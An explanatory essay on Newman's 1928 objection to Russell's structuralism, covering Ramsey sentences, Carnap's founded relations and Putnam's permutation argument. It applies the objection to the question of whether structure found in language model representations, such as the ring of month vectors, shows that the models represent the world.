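# Newman's objection and the structure language models inherit from text

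## What is being claimed when a language model is said to mirror the world?

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued that someone who knows only how the things in a domain are related, and nothing about what they are, knows almost nothing about the domain except how many things it contains. This argument, known as Newman's objection, now has a use in the study of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on text, and researchers who look inside them find patterns that resemble patterns in the world. The lists of numbers that a model computes for the names of the months lie in a circle, and a simple formula recovers a city's latitude and longitude from the numbers for its name. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces both patterns to regularities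 in the way people write. Some researchers go further and treat the resemblance as evidence that the model represents the months and the cities themselves. Newman's objection bears on this last step, because if structure is easy to match, a match may be weak evidence of what the structure stands for.

### From words to vectors

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention blends information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Finally, the network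 assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Training, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. An algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then changes the weights slightly so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. Developers repeat this step over collections that often contain trillions of words. They then train chatbots further on sample conversations and human rankings of answers.

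Training a language model to predict text doesn't give it a definition of any word, but words with similar meanings still end up with similar vectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) connects this with the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s and which holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts where it occurs. "Town" and "city" occur in much the same contexts, so a network that gives them similar vectors will make similar predictions around them, and those predictions will mostly be right.

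If a layer has *n* units, its activity at a given moment is a vector that can be treated as a point in an *n*-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. This is the model's activation space. A feature is a direction or region in this space that varies with some property of the input. One way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a simple separate classifier that tries to predict the property from the vector. Another is to compute a direction and test what it does, as Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) did in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations over passages that express it, subtracted the average over passages that do not, and scaled the result to length one. When they added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model was producing text, the concept generally appeared in the output.

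Points in a space stand in relations to one another, such as being closer together or farther apart. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "country", "town" and "city" in one cluster and "income", "payment" and "costs" in another, some distance away. Directions can matter too. In a well-known early result, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" was about the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

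### Structure and resemblance

A structure is a set of items with a pattern of relations among them, regardless of what the items are. For example, suppose six guests, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn, sit in that order round a table, and the host has a sheet of paper with six dots in a ring. The guests with the relation "sits beside" form one structure, and the dots with the relation "is next to on the paper" form another. If each guest is paired with a dot in seating order around the ring, two guests sit side by side exactly when their dots are neighbours.

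Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. More exactly, let R be a relation on the items of one structure and S its counterpart on the items of the other. An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing *f* of all the items of the first with all the items of the second, such that for any two items *x* and *y*:

R(*x*, *y*) holds if and only if S(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds.

The definition does not require the dots to resemble the guests, or the two relations to be of the same kind. Instead of drawing dots, the host could hand out napkins in red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, so that people who sit next to each other get neighbouring colours on the colour wheel. The napkins would also be isomorphic to the seating, even though closeness in colour is a different kind of relation from closeness in space.

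Resemblance also comes in degrees. Suppose that Ben and Cleo change places after the host has drawn the plan. The plan is still correct for 11 of the 15 pairs that six guests make. It wrongly puts Ada beside Ben and Cleo beside Dan, and it wrongly separates Ada from Cleo and Ben from Dan. At most, people find this kind of approximate match in a language model, so a claim of resemblance needs a measure of how good the match is and how good it would be by chance.

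Researchers mostly use a version of this idea that comes from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more similar to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the similarities among the representations match the similarities among the things represented. To test for one, a researcher tabulates the similarity of every pair of representations and of every pair of objects, then checks whether ranking the pairs by similarity gives the same order in both tables.

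Cowley and colleagues used this method to compare two regions within a single model, Google's small Gemma 2 2B. One region held 18 words and phrases for states of water, from "ice" to "steam", and the other held temperatures in degrees Celsius. They computed "moves" in each region, which are the differences between two vectors, such as the step from icy water to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C. They then measured how similar each move was to every other move in the same region. The two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. But corresponding moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07 (parallel vectors would score 1), so the two regions did not share a direction for "warmer".

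When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that boiling water might take the place of snow, the correlation fell only to an average of 0.31, because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the labels. A raw score of 0.3 would therefore have been no better than chance. The researchers also chose the pairing themselves, from what they knew about water, because trying every possible pairing would have taken more computation than they had. The high score shows that the vectors fit that pairing much better than they fit random pairings, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model picks the pairing out.

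### From things to text to model

That comparison was between two things inside the model. The claim that a model mirrors the world compares something inside the model with something outside it, and a model trained only on text has never had an actual month or city as input. If its vectors resemble the world's structure, the resemblance comes indirectly, through people who observe, remember and describe things (the describers). They produce text, and an algorithm fits the model to it. In the following sections, "inherited structure" means structure that reaches a model by this route.

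The months show how the chain works, and Karkada and colleagues have worked out its last link mathematically. They began with word-embedding models, very simple language models that learn only from how often two words occur near each other. Write P(*i*, *j*) for the probability that words *i* and *j* fall within the same short stretch of text, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) for the probabilities of each word alone. What shapes the vectors is approximately the quantity

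log [ P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*)) ],

which is positive when two words keep company more often than chance would predict. In real text the value for two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and it falls off with distance. The authors prove that if it depends on nothing else, the vector for a month at position *x*, with *x* running from −1 to 1 over the year, takes the form

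(*a*₁ cos π*x*, *a*₁ sin π*x*, *a*₂ cos 2π*x*, *a*₂ sin 2π*x*, …),

up to a constant factor and the choice of axes. With the fall-off that they observed, the sizes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on shrink along the list. The two largest coordinates trace a circle and the rest add ripples. They found this shape in vectors trained on Wikipedia and again inside a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle depends on months being mentioned together, as they are when people list them in order. They removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle survived in embedding models with a moderate number of dimensions. Their explanation is that many other words also vary with the time of year, so each month's position can be recovered from the rest of the vocabulary. This is good evidence that something outside the month names organises them. It could be the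 seasons or the way people write about the seasons, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the standard statement of the worry about text-only learning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen what the islanders talk about, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies pass as sensible, but when the islander writes about coconuts, the octopus has nothing that connects the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They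 also expected the octopus to fail when asked something practical about objects it had never met, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, and they restate the case with an octopus that nobody ever detects. The worry still applies, because it concerns what the signals are connected to, however good the replies are.

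As Williams observes, the octopus story is most persuasive to a reader who assumes that a signal can be connected to coconuts only through causal or informational contact with them. Resemblance seems to offer another way. The octopus's internal states for "coconut", "tree" and "beach" may be related to one another much as coconuts, trees and beaches are, and perhaps that is enough to connect those states to the things themselves.

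### Resemblance, information and aboutness

Whether it is enough depends on which claim is meant. The word "mirror" covers three, and writers often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the model's structure resembles the world's. This requires only that the model's elements can be paired with things in the world so that their relations match to some degree. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The resemblance would be real, but nobody would learn anything about the asteroids by studying the frog.

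A stronger claim is that the resemblance carries information about the world. This requires that the model's vectors would tend to have been different if the world had been different, so that the match isn't just luck. This is plausible because the model learns from text in which people describe the world. If the year had ten months, people would have written different text, and training would have produced a different ring of month vectors. Millière and Buckner accept that the training text arguably provides such a causal link, though an indirect one. Williams is more guarded because people so often write about what is absent, past, imaginary or false, and in those cases a word's occurrence is a poor sign of the thing it names.

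Carrying information about something is not enough to be about it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they can't be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner make the capacity for error the mark of a genuine representation. The seating plan has this capacity, because it becomes wrong when Ben and Cleo change places. Suppose that six strangers across town happen to be sitting in a ring as well. The plan matches their table perfectly, but it is not a plan of their table, so it doesn't become wrong if two of them swap seats. To say that a model's features are about the world is to say that they have content in this sense, that there is a target against which they count as correct or incorrect. The host's intention determines which dinner the plan is about. It is much less clear what could determine what a vector inside a language model is about.

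Much of the research on language models moves from the claim that a model's structure resembles the world to the claim that it represents the world, with little argument for the step. Williams objects that any such resemblance has two other possible explanations. It may be a coincidence, and Newman's argument suggests that coincidences of structure are very easy to find. Or the model may match the statistics of language, which themselves match the world, so that its likeness to the world is a side effect. The second explanation seems more pressing for inherited structure. A model learns its circle of months from text, which makes coincidence hard to believe but also puts text between the model and the calendar. People's beliefs about the months have roughly the same ring structure as the months themselves, and so do the frequencies with which the months' names occur together. The question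 is whether a resemblance inherited from human descriptions can single out the world, rather than the beliefs or the text, as what the model represents.

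## What did Newman prove about knowing only structure?

Newman wrote his paper against Bertrand Russell, who had argued a year earlier that people can know the structure of the physical world but nothing else about it. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) wanted to explain how physics is connected with its evidence. Astronomers test their theories by looking for an eclipse at the predicted time, but the theories describe the sun and the moon, not anyone seeing them. Physicists also believe in things that nobody perceives, such as electrons. Russell needed to explain what people could learn about such things through perception.

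### Why Russell thought that only structure is knowable

When several people look at a table from different sides, their experiences, which Russell called percepts, differ roughly according to the laws of perspective. We can arrange these percepts in a space around a common centre, where the table is. Russell's "causal theory of perception" assumes that in places where nobody is looking, other events surround the same centre, obey the same kind of laws and connect with the percepts. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, but defended it as he would any scientific hypothesis, because it made the laws simpler and more continuous.

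Russell then asked how much anyone could find out about the unperceived events. Light turns into a different physical process when it reaches the eye, so a percept need not be like whatever caused it. But he assumed that when two percepts differ, their stimuli differ too. If someone hears notes of different pitches, the stimuli must also form a series, ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch, although hearing doesn't reveal what that property is. Similarly, one may draw conclusions about the stimuli from the difference between blue and red, but not from the blueness of blue. If one person saw red wherever another saw green, and the reverse, neither would ever discover it, and physics would be unaffected. Russell concluded that the right attitude to the physical world was "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties".

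According to Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, Newman had heard Russell lecture on parts of the theory in Cambridge in 1926 and had helped him with two chapters of the book. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, found much to like in the theory, which allowed for some knowledge of the unperceived world, the sort of thing one could tell a blind man about a picture, and explained why the rest could not be known. He also thought that some real scientific questions were about structure. He took the claim that matter consists of atoms to mean that its parts fall into groups, as the passages and halls of the London Underground fall into stations that a map can show as single dots. Physicists have to settle by evidence whether matter has this pattern, but Newman objected that Russell's theory, taken strictly, made the answer trivial.

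### The proof

If Russell was right, the most anyone can know about the physical world is that there is some relation R among the things in it under which they have structure W. A physicist might know W in complete detail, say as a diagram of dots and lines, but she would know only that R exists. Newman objected that such a relation always exists, whatever the things are like, as long as there are the right number of them.

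The proof starts with *n* items, a relation R that holds between some of them, and any other collection of *n* things.

1. Choose a one-to-one pairing *f* that gives each of the original items a partner in the second collection. There is always at least one, because the collections are the same size. It doesn't have to respect any likeness between partners.
2. Define a relation S on the second collection by copying R across. S holds between two things exactly when R holds between their partners: S = { (*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) : R(*x*, *y*) }.
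3. Compare the two relations. S holds exactly where R holds between the partners, so *f* is an isomorphism, and the second collection, with S, has the same structure as the first.

The same construction works for relations among three or more things. A collection with more than *n* members has a part with exactly *n*, and that part can carry a copy of the structure. So if we are told only that *some* relation gives a collection the structure W, we learn only how many things the collection contains.

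Russell's own logic allows step 2, though the step can look like cheating because S is introduced only for the proof. Russell had defined a relation as a set of pairs (or of longer sequences), and any such set would do, however miscellaneous. Newman saw no way to resist the argument except to reject or restrict this definition, and several later replies to him try to find a restriction that works.

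Newman also considered whether Russell could name the relation. Russell's candidate was "causal continuity", which holds between events that are causally next to each other. But if "causal continuity" is a label for whatever relation gives the world the structure W, the label adds nothing. And if Russell knew directly what causal continuity was, he knew something about the physical world besides its structure.

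### Three towns and a drawer

Aberdeen is north of Leeds and Dover, and Leeds is north of Dover. We can pair Aberdeen with a spoon, Leeds with a key and Dover with a coin, and relate one object to another whenever the first object's town is north of the second's. The spoon is then related to the key and the coin, and the key is related to the coin. This relation has exactly the structure that "north of" has on the towns.

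That pairing was one of 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 that would have worked equally well, since Aberdeen could have any of three partners, Leeds either of the remaining two, and Dover the last. Changing the pairing and carrying the relation along with it is called relabelling. It moves the items to different places in the same structure.

| Partners of Aberdeen, Leeds, Dover | Copy of "north of" holds from | Copy of "between" puts in the middle |
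|---|---|---|
| spoon, key, coin | spoon to key, spoon to coin, key to coin | key |
| coin, key, spoon | coin to key, coin to spoon, key to spoon | key |
| key, spoon, coin | key to spoon, key to coin, spoon to coin | spoon |
| coin, spoon, key | coin to spoon, coin to key, spoon to key | spoon |
| spoon, coin, key | spoon to coin, spoon to key, coin to key | coin |
| key, coin, spoon | key to coin, key to spoon, coin to spoon | coin |

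The six pairings produce six different relations for "north of", one for each order of the three objects, but only three for "between". Leeds lies between Aberdeen and Dover, so the copied relation depends only on which object is paired with Leeds. Swapping the objects paired with Aberdeen and Dover reverses the order but leaves the same object in the middle.

Exchanging Aberdeen and Dover is a symmetry of "between", a way of swapping a structure's own items that leaves all its relations unchanged. Leaving every item where it is also counts as a symmetry, so "between" has two and "north of" has one. In general, for a structure with *n* items and *s* symmetries,

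number of distinct copies = *n*! / *s*.

To see why, suppose that two pairings *f* and *g* yield the same copy. Following *f* from each original item to its partner, then *g* back from that partner to an original item, rearranges the original items without changing R, so it is a symmetry. Conversely, applying a symmetry and then *f* gives the same copy as *f* alone. Each copy therefore comes from exactly *s* of the *n*! pairings.

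The relation "sits beside" among the six guests at the earlier dinner party has 12 symmetries, because the host can rotate everyone around the table in six ways, counting no move at all, and can do the same after reversing the seating order. Six people can be arranged in 720 ways, so there are 720 / 12 = 60 different relations with this structure among them. In Newman's own example, one of four objects bears a relation to each of the other three. Those three can change places freely, so the relation has six symmetries and 24 / 6 = 4 copies, one for each object that could be the one related to the other three. A relation that holds between every two items has only one copy, because no rearrangement changes it.

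Symmetries also matter when someone fixes the relation on the drawer *before* choosing a pairing, for instance by laying the objects in a row and using "to the left of". If that relation has the same structure as the one on the map, exactly *s* of the pairings are isomorphisms. Only one pairing matches "north of" with "to the left of", while two match "between" on the map with "between" in the row. When *s* is 1, fixing both relations determines which item goes with which. Newman's construction fixes only the relation on the map, so all six pairings succeed, each with a relation on the drawer defined to fit it.

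### Claims about a relation that someone has specified

Newman said explicitly that his argument doesn't apply to claims about "a given, definite, relation". For example, someone might claim that the spoon in the drawer is heavier than the key, and the key heavier than the coin. This would be false if the objects were in any of the five other orders or if two of them weighed the same, and a kitchen scale could settle it. The copied relation S exists whatever the objects weigh, so its existence adds nothing to what we already know about the drawer.

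The problem is also narrower than a general doubt about which things a theory concerns. Russell noticed that geometry can be read as a theory about sets of numbers instead of points in physical space, and he chose the physical reading because it connects with perception. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that Newman's difficulty remains after this choice, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, a version of a paper they first published in 1985. Perception may show that physics is about the causes of percepts rather than numbers, but it does not follow that anyone has picked out a particular relation among those causes. Every structure compatible with how many causes there are is present among them.

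People can specify "heavier than" because they can lift things and put them on scales. On Russell's theory, nobody could specify a relation between unperceived events in a comparable way, because perception revealed only their structure. Newman concluded that Russell had to admit at least one piece of knowledge that wasn't structural. To know anything about unperceived events beyond their existence and number, people must grasp directly what it is for two of them to be causally next to each other, or to happen near each other in space and time. The claim that the world has structure W with respect to that relation would then be substantial. But Newman saw problems with this exception. People get the idea of nearness from percepts that occur together, and they would have to extend it to events inside an atom. Once Russell allowed one exception, he would also need a reason to refuse others.

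Russell accepted the objection almost at once. In a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, which Grattan-Guinness transcribes, he admitted that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial" and said he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. He agreed that ascribing a structure to the physical world, without saying anything more, amounts to a claim about its cardinal number, the number of things in it. He added that even this might not be quite trivial if the number is finite.

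Russell also said that he had never really meant that *nothing* but structure is known. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space and time. In particular, he had assumed that a percept and an unperceived event could be "co-punctual", meaning that they share a common region, and he thought people could perceive this relation when it held among their own percepts. He had not worked out how far these assumptions would answer Newman's objection. Newman replied in May that he was not sure "causal proximity" between unperceived events had a clear enough meaning for this purpose.

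Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes the usual reading of Russell's letter. He argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text, and that this matters a good deal for how Russell saw the challenge. Newman's proof does not depend on who is right. Russell never published a reply, but Grattan-Guinness finds an echo of the exchange in Russell's 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. There Russell wrote that a claim about the geometry of space-time has substantial empirical content if the ordering relation comes from experience, but not otherwise. Demopoulos and Friedman think Russell dropped the claim that physical knowledge is purely structural without ever explaining how non-structural knowledge could arise.

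### Scientific theories and Ramsey sentences

Scientists have theories that connect unobservable things with observations. They claim more than that the world has some structure, so Newman's objection to Russell might seem not to apply to them. Philosophers now usually discuss the objection in a form that takes this into account, using a device that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge colleague of Russell and Newman, proposed in 1929.

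Take a very small theory: everyone who coughs carries a germ, and everyone who carries a germ has a fever. Suppose that people can observe coughs and fevers but not germs. To form the Ramsey sentence, replace "germ" and "carries" with variables and put "there are" in front. The result is that there are a kind Z of unobservable thing and a relation Y such that everyone who coughs bears Y to something of kind Z, and everyone who bears Y to something of kind Z has a fever. In symbols, if the theory is Θ(O, M, T), with O for the observational terms, M for the "mixed" terms that relate observable to unobservable things, and T for the purely theoretical terms, its Ramsey sentence is

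∃Y ∃Z Θ(O, Y, Z).

Demopoulos and Friedman argue that Russell's 1927 position amounts to accepting sentences of this kind as the proper way to state scientific knowledge. Such sentences keep the meanings of the observational words and replace the rest of the vocabulary with a pattern that some relations or other must fit.

Apart from the link between coughs and fevers, the Ramsey sentence requires only that there be enough unobservable things. It is false if somebody coughs without a fever. But suppose that everyone who coughs has a fever, and take any unobservable thing, such as an electron on Jupiter. Let Z be the kind that has this electron as its only member, and let Y hold between it and each person who coughs. Both halves of the sentence are then true, even if no one is carrying a germ. If we add to the theory that each person who coughs carries a germ that nobody else carries, a single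 electron is no longer enough, but any collection of unobservable things at least as numerous as the coughing people will do.

Demopoulos and Friedman claimed that this holds in general. If a theory is consistent and all its purely observational consequences are true, the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows by logic or set theory, given a domain of the right size. All theories with the same observational consequences would then be equally true. Russell had rejected phenomenalism, the view that statements about the physical world reduce to statements about perceptions, but his own theory would have led him back to it. Hilary Putnam later used a closely related construction against some realist theories of reference.

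Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), found that the claim was nearly right and proved a corrected version. His theorem concerns the models of a theory, where a model is any collection of objects and relations in which the theory holds. The Ramsey sentence of Θ is true if and only if Θ has a model that meets three conditions:

- it is full, which means that every relation on its objects counts as existing;
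- it is empirically correct, which means that its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the real world;
- it has the same number of theoretical objects as the real world has.

One half of the proof starts from a true Ramsey sentence. If it is true, some relations among real things fit the theory, and those things with those relations form a model of the right kind. The other half starts from a model that meets the conditions, and Ketland uses Newman's copying twice. He pairs the model's observable objects with the real ones in a way that preserves the observational relations, which is possible because the model is empirically correct. He pairs its theoretical objects with real unobservable things in any way, which is possible because there are equally many of each. He then copies the mixed and theoretical relations across both pairings. The copies are relations among real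 things that fit the theory, so its Ramsey sentence is true.

The correction concerns what it takes for a theory to agree with observation. A theory can have only true observational consequences and still have no model whose observable part matches the real one. The difference between these two conditions is small for most purposes, but Ketland gives an example from mathematical logic, with ordinary arithmetic in place of the observable world. When a certain theory of truth is added to arithmetic, no false arithmetical statement follows. But for one particular property, one can prove in the theory that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it and so on for every number, and also that something has it. These statements can all be true only in a model with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. In science, Ketland thinks, a case like this would presumably depend on whether there are infinitely many observable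 things.

The theorem matters more to philosophers called structural realists, who look for a position between believing everything in a successful theory and believing only that it fits the observations. Some of them identify the structure they believe in with the Ramsey sentence. The theorem then implies that they believe only that the theory fits the observations and that the world contains the right number of things. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, objects that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. He is right that a Ramsey sentence isn't merely a statement about the number of things, since a cough without a fever would refute the one above. But Ketland's second condition already covers everything observable, and the Ramsey sentence adds only a claim about how many things there are.

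The theorem depends on how Ketland sets up the problem. He assumes a clean division between observable and unobservable things, which he admits is artificial, because a quantity such as length has to be split into separate relations depending on which sort of thing it applies to. He replaces mixed terms as well as theoretical ones with variables, so "carries" loses its meaning along with "germ". He also requires full models, in which any set of pairs counts as a relation, as it did for Russell. The theorem is about Ramsey sentences, not the theories they come from. If everyone's cough and fever came from breathing in metal fumes, the theory about germs would be false, but its Ramsey sentence would still be true.

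## Which replies to Newman restore a constraint?

Newman's construction works because any set of pairs counts as a relation, so one way to resist it is to say that only some sets of pairs count. The claim "the world has structure W" would then mean that a relation from this restricted class gives the world that structure. The claim could be false if the class doesn't contain relations of every structure. The difficulty is to say which relations belong to the class without relying on more than Russell thought anyone could know.

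### "Real" relations and "important" ones

Newman himself considered this reply, in which Russell could claim that a "real" relation gives the world structure W. On this reply, a relation is "fictitious" if it is only a list of the things it joins, and "real" otherwise. For example, given four objects *a*, α, β and γ, a relation defined by listing the pairs *a* with α, *a* with β and *a* with γ is fictitious.

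Newman replied that this would exclude nothing. He granted that he could prove little about objects of which nothing at all is known, since nobody could even name them. But Russell's physicist knows at least one structure, so she can draw a map of it and give each event the name of its partner on the map. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" then holds between *a* and each of α, β and γ. These are the pairs on the list, and by the definition the relation isn't fictitious. A similar trick works for any structure and any number of events.

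Newman agreed that a relation between the labels of events might be trivial, but he argued that to exclude it, Russell would have to separate trivial relations from important ones. Russell had called the physical interpretation of geometry the "important" one, but there he could appeal to its connection with perception. He has no such criterion for relations between unperceived events if we know only their structure. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

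He also noticed that even with a defensible class of important relations, someone would still have to show that some structures are missing from it. Experience with familiar things suggested to him that none would be. The three towns are an example, with six possible orders. "North of" and "south of" give Aberdeen, Leeds, Dover and the reverse. "Has more people than" and "has fewer people than" give Leeds, Aberdeen, Dover and the reverse. Alphabetical order, forwards and backwards, gives the last two. Since familiar relations produce every possible order, learning that some familiar relation puts the towns in a certain order tells us nothing about them.

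Restricting the allowed relations can impose a substantial constraint if the class of relations is small compared with the number of possible structures. This condition is easier to meet when there are more items. Ten towns have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a class of a hundred relations can supply at most a hundred of them. The claim that one of those relations puts the towns in a given order would then be false for nearly every order.

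### Carnap's founded relations

Rudolf Carnap met the same problem in *The Logical Structure of the World* (the *Aufbau*), published in 1928, the same year as Newman's paper. He wanted to define all the concepts of science from a single relation between one person's momentary experiences. He called it recollection of similarity, and it holds when someone remembers an earlier experience as partly similar to a present one. Finally, he wanted to remove even the relation's name, so that science would consist entirely of statements about structure. He would say only that there is a relation from which the other concepts can be constructed in a certain way. But he saw that consistently swapping experiences in the pairs linked by the original relation would produce other sets of pairs that made this statement equally true.

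Carnap's solution was to count only "founded" relations, which correspond to natural relations that people can experience. The pairs in a founded relation have something noticeable in common. For example, pairs of experiences that resemble each other have that resemblance in common, whereas a relabelled copy of the relation is just a list of pairs. Carnap proposed adding "founded" to logic as an undefined basic concept, and he assumed that only one founded relation would fit a sufficiently detailed description.

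Carnap's requirement that relations be founded does restore a constraint, but it conflicts with the thesis he wanted to defend, because knowing that a relation is founded means knowing something about it besides its pattern. Treating "founded" as a word of logic hides this conflict without resolving it. Logical words such as "not" and "every" apply in the same way after any relabelling of the objects. "Founded" can't be such a word, because it has to distinguish a relation from its relabelled copies. The reply is also limited in scope. Carnap's basic relation held between experiences, where it makes sense to ask what someone can notice, whereas Russell needed relations between events that nobody experiences.

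### Relations known by acquaintance

In his letter to Newman, Russell relied on the overlap that people perceive among their own percepts, and assumed that the same relation extends to unperceived events. He used "acquaintance" to mean direct awareness of something, as opposed to knowing it only through a description.

Newman illustrates why this would help with the analogy of a large white screen on which small patches reveal a red pattern when treated. If the patches contain arcs that fit together into a set of concentric circles, we can reasonably infer that the circles continue across the untreated part. This inference has content because the arcs are arranged in space and the untreated part is in the same space. If "circles" meant only some relation with the right structure, the untreated part would contain circles whatever was on it.

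The weak point is the word "same". People learn what overlap is from percepts, but countless relations agree with overlap on every pair of percepts and differ from it everywhere else, so acquaintance with the examples doesn't determine which relation is meant. Newman saw that a phenomenalist escapes this problem, because talk about other people's percepts concerns a kind of thing everyone is already acquainted with.

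*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection threatens every causal theory of perception, and offers a relational account in reply. If perceiving a table is a relation to the table itself, and not an effect from which one infers a table, then people can be acquainted with how the table is related to the chair. This would give them specified relations between ordinary objects, but not, by itself, between electrons.

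In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis rejects the demand for a constraint. He argues that Newman never showed that claims of structural knowledge are uninformative. Drawing on W. V. Quine's view that what a theory is about is settled only relative to some other language, he adds that such claims may be the most we can hope for. Perhaps they are, but this wouldn't restore the content that the copying construction removes.

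### Putnam's permutation argument

Quine's view is about what words refer to, and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam applied the copying construction to that question. Suppose someone's theory of the three towns consists of all the true sentences she can form from their names, "is on the coast", "is north of" and logical words. We can then reassign each name to the next town and adjust the predicates to match.

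| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Aberdeen" | Aberdeen | Leeds |
| "Leeds" | Leeds | Dover |
| "Dover" | Dover | Aberdeen |
| "is on the coast" | Aberdeen, Dover | Leeds, Aberdeen |
| "is north of" | Aberdeen to Leeds, Aberdeen to Dover, Leeds to Dover | Leeds to Dover, Leeds to Aberdeen, Dover to Aberdeen |

"Aberdeen is north of Leeds" is now true if Leeds bears the new relation to Dover, which it does. "Leeds is on the coast" is still false, because "Leeds" now refers to Dover and the predicate no longer applies to Dover.

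The general argument uses a permutation π, which is a one-to-one pairing of a collection with itself. If a name used to refer to *x*, let it refer to π(*x*). If a predicate R used to hold of (*x*, *y*), let it hold of (π(*x*), π(*y*)) and of nothing else. Then for names *a* and *b* that used to refer to *x* and *y*:

R(*a*, *b*) is true on the new interpretation if and only if it was true on the old one.

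This follows because π never maps two towns to the same town, so (π(*x*), π(*y*)) is among the new pairs only if (*x*, *y*) was among the old ones. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, and "every town" still covers the same three towns, so no sentence changes its truth value. The towns have 3! = 6 interpretations, including the usual one, that give every sentence the same truth value.

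The interpretations can be chosen so that they would still agree on which sentences are true if the towns were arranged differently. Putnam showed how in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In his reinterpretation, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees in any possible situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual meanings. If no cat is on a mat, they apply to cherries and quarks respectively. The sentence is then true in exactly the situations where it would normally be true, although in the actual world it is about cherries. Putnam did not accept that reference is this indeterminate. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, he considered it an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is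 independently of any theory, so that even an ideal theory might be false.

Newman asked whether the claim that some relation has a certain structure has any content beyond the number of objects. In his permutation argument, Putnam took a theory whose content was not in question, assumed it was true, and asked whether its truth fixes what its words refer to. A reply to one of these arguments therefore needn't answer the other. For example, Newman's objection doesn't apply to claims about a specified relation such as "heavier than", but Putnam could still ask what makes those words refer to weight.

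In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) also gave an argument much closer to Newman's. He mapped a model of a theory one-to-one into the world and defined the theory's relations there by copying the model's, which makes the theory true under that interpretation. In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) named the result after Putnam and noted that Newman had anticipated it. Lewis thought it needed no deep theorem, only a consistent theory and a world with enough things in it. The paradox is that a consistent theory of everything could hardly be false. As *Lewis on magnetism* stresses, the target is the truth of the whole theory, so a reply has to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true.

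### Is a constraint "just more theory"?

Lewis traced the paradox to global descriptivism, the theory that all our words refer to whatever would make our total theory true. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because "committed" and "murders" already have meanings. If we introduce our entire vocabulary this way, no word has an independent meaning that could fix what the others refer to. Copying will then supply an interpretation that makes our total theory true, unless that theory is inconsistent or the world is too small.

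We could try to supply the missing constraint by saying that "Aberdeen" refers to the town that stands in the right causal relation to people's use of the name. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. Suppose we add the sentence "The word 'Aberdeen' refers to Aberdeen" to the theory of the towns, then permute the towns as before but leave the words themselves where they are. "Refers to" now relates the word to Leeds instead of Aberdeen. The sentence remains true because the name at the end of it also now refers to Leeds. A sentence about causes would remain true in the same way, with a new interpretation for "causes".

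Azzouni points out that Putnam always introduced his permutation arguments with "operational" and "theoretical" constraints. Theoretical constraints are sentences that an interpretation has to make true, and Azzouni agrees that they can do little to fix reference on their own. Operational constraints connect sentences with observations and measurements. If they only determine which sentences people should accept, they don't help fix reference either, since every permuted interpretation makes the same sentences true.

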